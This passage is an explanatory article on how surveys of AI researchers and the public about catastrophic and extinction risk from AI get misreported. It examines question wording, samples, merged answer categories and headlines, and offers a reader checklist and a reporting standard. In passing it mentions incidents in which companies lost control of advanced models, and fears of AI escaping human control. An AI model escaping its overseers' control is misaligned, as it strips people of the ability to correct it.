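Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake because they overlap. In the team's example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

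The assumed conditions matter about as much as the outcome. When the Delphi experts assumed that the world would adopt pragmatic measures against AI risks, the number of risks at 10% or more fell from 18 to 5. A writer could accurately report either number in a headline about the same panel. The team describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warns that small changes in its definitions could move some risks above or below that level.

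The word "experts" covers very different populations. A reader could easily assume that the "350 Experts" in the title of Brandt and Segal's article were AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. In April and May 2026, the institute asked this panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, which is also a different question. Some people may belong to more than one of these populations. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors served on its panel.

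Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. This is a sensible way to find people with developed views, including critics, but researchers who never think about the subject were unlikely to be included. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 20 out of 25 would be consistent with about 61% to 91% of the field.

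Field (2026) later stated the finding more strongly in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writing that researchers at top AI companies are worried about automating one job "above all others: their own". The interviewees had called this one of the most severe and urgent risks, which doesn't mean they ranked it first. Only 11 of them worked, or had worked, at the leading companies.

The interview study's abstract and detailed results give different counts for mixed answers. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer about deployment: 10 expected companies to keep such systems internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave what the researchers call nuanced answers. Even if all six nuanced answers counted as "internal", the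 total would be 16. The abstract may use a looser definition, but a reader who sees only the 17 won't know that many of these predictions had qualifications.

Brandt and Segal report a similar two-way split. In the CFR survey, 46% expected a few actors to control the development of the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. They add that few experts landed between these options. But the two figures total 100%, so any experts in between must have been counted in one of them.

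*Safety Takes a Back Seat* explains that IST's 61% are respondents who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. The figure therefore depends on two judgments by each respondent. Suppose one respondent thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 1%, while another thinks it is 20% and would accept 30%. Only the first counts toward the 61%, although the second thinks catastrophe is ten times more likely. The result is useful for studying how people weigh risk against national advantage, but it can't be compared with a survey that asks only for a probability.

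IST also describes the outcome in two ways. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* calls it an "AI-induced catastrophe". In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says the result concerns humans losing control over AI. A terrorist attack planned with AI would fit the first description but not the second.

Surveys are easiest to compare when researchers repeat the same question, as AI Impacts did in 2016, 2022 and 2023, or ask it of two groups at about the same time, as Pew did with experts and the public. A survey's date matters even within a single year. Tkeshelashvili said that recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models happened after the IST survey closed on July 15, and would surely have influenced the answers had they happened earlier.

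### "Slowing or stopping"

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers. According to the article's summary, more than half of them favored "slowing or stopping" the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The summary doesn't name the survey or give its question, so anyone who wants to repeat the figure should find the questionnaire first. "More than half" could mean that 50% favor slowing and 5% favor stopping, or the reverse. Those results would have very different implications for a government considering a ban.

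Polls of the American public show how much the combined figure can obscure. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), an article for the news site Tech Policy Press, gives the wording, dates, sample size, margin of error and full range of answers for each of five polls. The headline figures ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | What the question was about | Answers |
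| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the "use of artificial intelligence" is moving too quickly or too slowly | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI development | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | The same, but with "until their safety can be evaluated" after both "stop" and "slow down" | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
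| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast or not fast enough | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same choice within two weeks of each other, but Quinnipiac found two and a half times as much support for stopping. Its question described a temporary stop and gave a reason for it, so it probably drew support from some people who would have rejected an indefinite one. Support for some kind of restraint was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. These combined figures don't show that people who wanted to stop made up 22% of that group in the CBS poll and 39% in the Quinnipiac poll.

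CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* kept the two answers separate by stating in its headline that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". This is better than merging them, but "Americans" overstates the support for slowing down, which 43% chose. Restraint has majority support only if the 12% who wanted to stop development are included.

Hendrix's headline also combines two kinds of question. Three of the polls asked whether AI is moving too fast, and two asked what companies should do about it. A person could think that AI is moving too fast and still want US companies to keep their pace because of competition from China. However, Hendrix printed the wording next to each result, so readers can separate the two kinds themselves. He kept an apparent misprint in one pollster's question ("right place" instead of "right pace") and pointed it out.

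O'Donovan and colleagues had asked researchers about the speed of AI development in their 2024 UCL survey. Tech Brew reported that four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Comparing this result with Sandle's "more than half" does not show that support for slowing down has grown, because people who disagree with "as quickly as possible" may want to keep the current pace, slow down or stop.

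Support for slowing down also doesn't show that someone expects a catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt mainly because they fear that AI will escape human control. They point out that people without that fear could still support a halt, for instance because they worry about mass unemployment or unstable relations between countries. Conversely, people who see a large risk may oppose slowing down if they think a less careful company or country would take the lead.

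Support for a slower pace can also be conditional. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a public discussion in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored slower development but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible. A survey with only the question "Should AI development slow down?" would not record that condition.

### Claim 1: "Only about 5% of researchers see a high chance of extinction"

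This claim treats a probability as a share of people. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%. This means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, not that only 5% of them were worried.

The share of respondents who saw a "high" chance depends on the cutoff for "high". On the general direct question, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%. On the question about long-run outcomes, about 10% gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For that share to fall to 5%, the cutoff would have to be above 25%, and a writer using such a cutoff should state it.

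Two news reports got the statistic right. Scientific American wrote that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and it included disempowerment in the outcome. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that a majority gave at least 5%, and kept the condition that AI becomes more capable than people. But that majority, 58%, came from the long-run question, whose worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which the article called an "extinction-level event". Its headline also attributed the estimate to "researchers" in general, although 42% of respondents gave less than 5%.

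The data would support this sentence:

In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 47% of those asked gave a chance of 10% or more.

### Claim 2: "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction"

This claim circulated in 2023. Grace and colleagues didn't run their third survey until that fall, and news coverage of the results appeared in January 2024, so earlier versions of the claim must be based on the 2022 survey.

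The claim could be based on either of two survey questions from 2022. The first asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The second asked directly about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Versions of the claim that mention losing control probably come from the second question.

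The whole survey received 738 responses, so at most 738 people answered either question, and the direct question went to only some of them. In 2023, 661 people answered the version about losing control, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. The sampling margin on the 51% is about 4 percentage points, so "about half" is a fair description of those respondents.

The rest of the sentence contains larger mistakes. Neither question was about extinction alone, and the long-run one also assumed that very powerful machines will exist. "AI researchers" also suggests the whole field, but the 2022 survey team contacted people who had published at two conferences, and only 17% of them replied. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies calls the respondents conference "attendees", but the team selected them because they had written papers.

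A current claim about the long-run question should also include the lower figure from 2023, although that survey covered more venues:

In 2022, 48% of the AI researchers who answered a survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. In 2023, 38% did.

### Claim 3: "Broad consensus" on misaligned AI

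Scher and colleagues claim there is "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe and that the danger is serious enough to need action. They cite one source directly for this claim, then mention the 2023 statement on extinction risk, Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of a catastrophic result, and the 38% figure from the 2023 survey.

None of the three items cited establishes a consensus. The statement shows that hundreds of prominent people gave the risk a high priority, but not how many others would have refused to sign. Bengio is one person, and the 38% is a minority. The other 62% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance. The survey question also didn't specify that the outcome had to result from misalignment, so a respondent could have been thinking of a dictator who used obedient AI to seize permanent power.

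Scher and colleagues then quote company leaders, including Sam Altman, who described superhuman AI as "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence. They don't date the quotation, which is from February 2015. In late 2023, Altman said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

The paper could have used stronger evidence, such as the direct question about losing control, which is much closer to misalignment. On that question, 51% of respondents gave the risk at least a 10% chance. The claim is also partly about priorities, and people can agree that a threat deserves attention while disagreeing about how large it is. Of the researchers who answered the relevant question in the 2023 survey, 54% called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field. In Field's small and probably self-selected sample, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should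 be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This evidence supports "widespread concern" but not "broad consensus", which implies that few experts disagree. Scher and colleagues themselves write earlier in the paper that experts "differ in their assessment of the situation". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and how to address them, and predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". That is only a prediction, but it suggests that people who take the risk seriously can doubt that a consensus exists.

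A version that the data would support is:

In a 2023 survey, 51% of 661 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, though estimates varied widely.

### A checklist for readers

1. Find the questionnaire or the original statement. If an article cites another article, keep going until you reach the people who collected the answers.
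2. Check whether the number is a probability or a share of people. "5%" can be either, and the sentence should make sense only one way.
3. Look up how many people answered that particular question, who they were, and how many the researchers invited.
4. Compare the outcome in the claim with the outcome in the question. IFLScience described the 36% of language researchers who found a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible as believing that AI could lead to "humanity's destruction", which the survey statement didn't mention.
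5. Look for a date and a condition, and check that the claim includes both.
6. Find out where the middle answers went. If two percentages add up to 100, someone may have dropped or reassigned the people who were undecided.
7. Separate any answers that the writer has added together, especially "slow" and "stop", or "agree" and "weakly agree".
8. Decide whether the question was about a belief, a worry, a priority or a policy.
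9. Check when people answered, and whether the same researchers have asked the question again since.
10. Write the opposite headline from the same data. If "62% of researchers put the risk below 10%" is as accurate as the original claim, the word "consensus" is probably too strong.

A reader short on time should start with the second and fourth checks, which need no statistics and would have revealed the worst errors in the first two claims above.

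### A reporting standard for authors

| What to publish | Minimum detail |
| --- | --- |
| Question | The exact wording and all the answer options, including "don't know" |
| People | How the researchers found them, how many they invited, and how many answered this question |
| Time | The dates of the survey, or the date of each quotation |
| Outcome | The threshold for words like "catastrophic", the deadline, and anything respondents had to assume |
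| Results | For shares, every answer category before any merging; for probabilities, the median, the mean and the spread |
| Coding | The rules, the agreement between coders, and the original text of mixed and disputed statements |
| Uncertainty | Sampling error, non-response and classification error, each reported separately |
| Summary sentence | The same outcome, condition and verb as the question |

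Authors should copy survey questions exactly from the questionnaire, because even a small change in wording can alter the meaning. Karanam gives the UCL survey's open question as "What worries you most about AI?", but the paper by O’Donovan and colleagues has "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The shorter version omits the limit of one worry.

A summary that meets the standard need not be long. For the Delphi study's highest estimate, it could read:

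In late 2025, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, their mean estimate was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9–26.4%).

The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. It doesn't mean that the experts were 95% sure the real risk was in that range, and authors should say so wherever readers might think it does.
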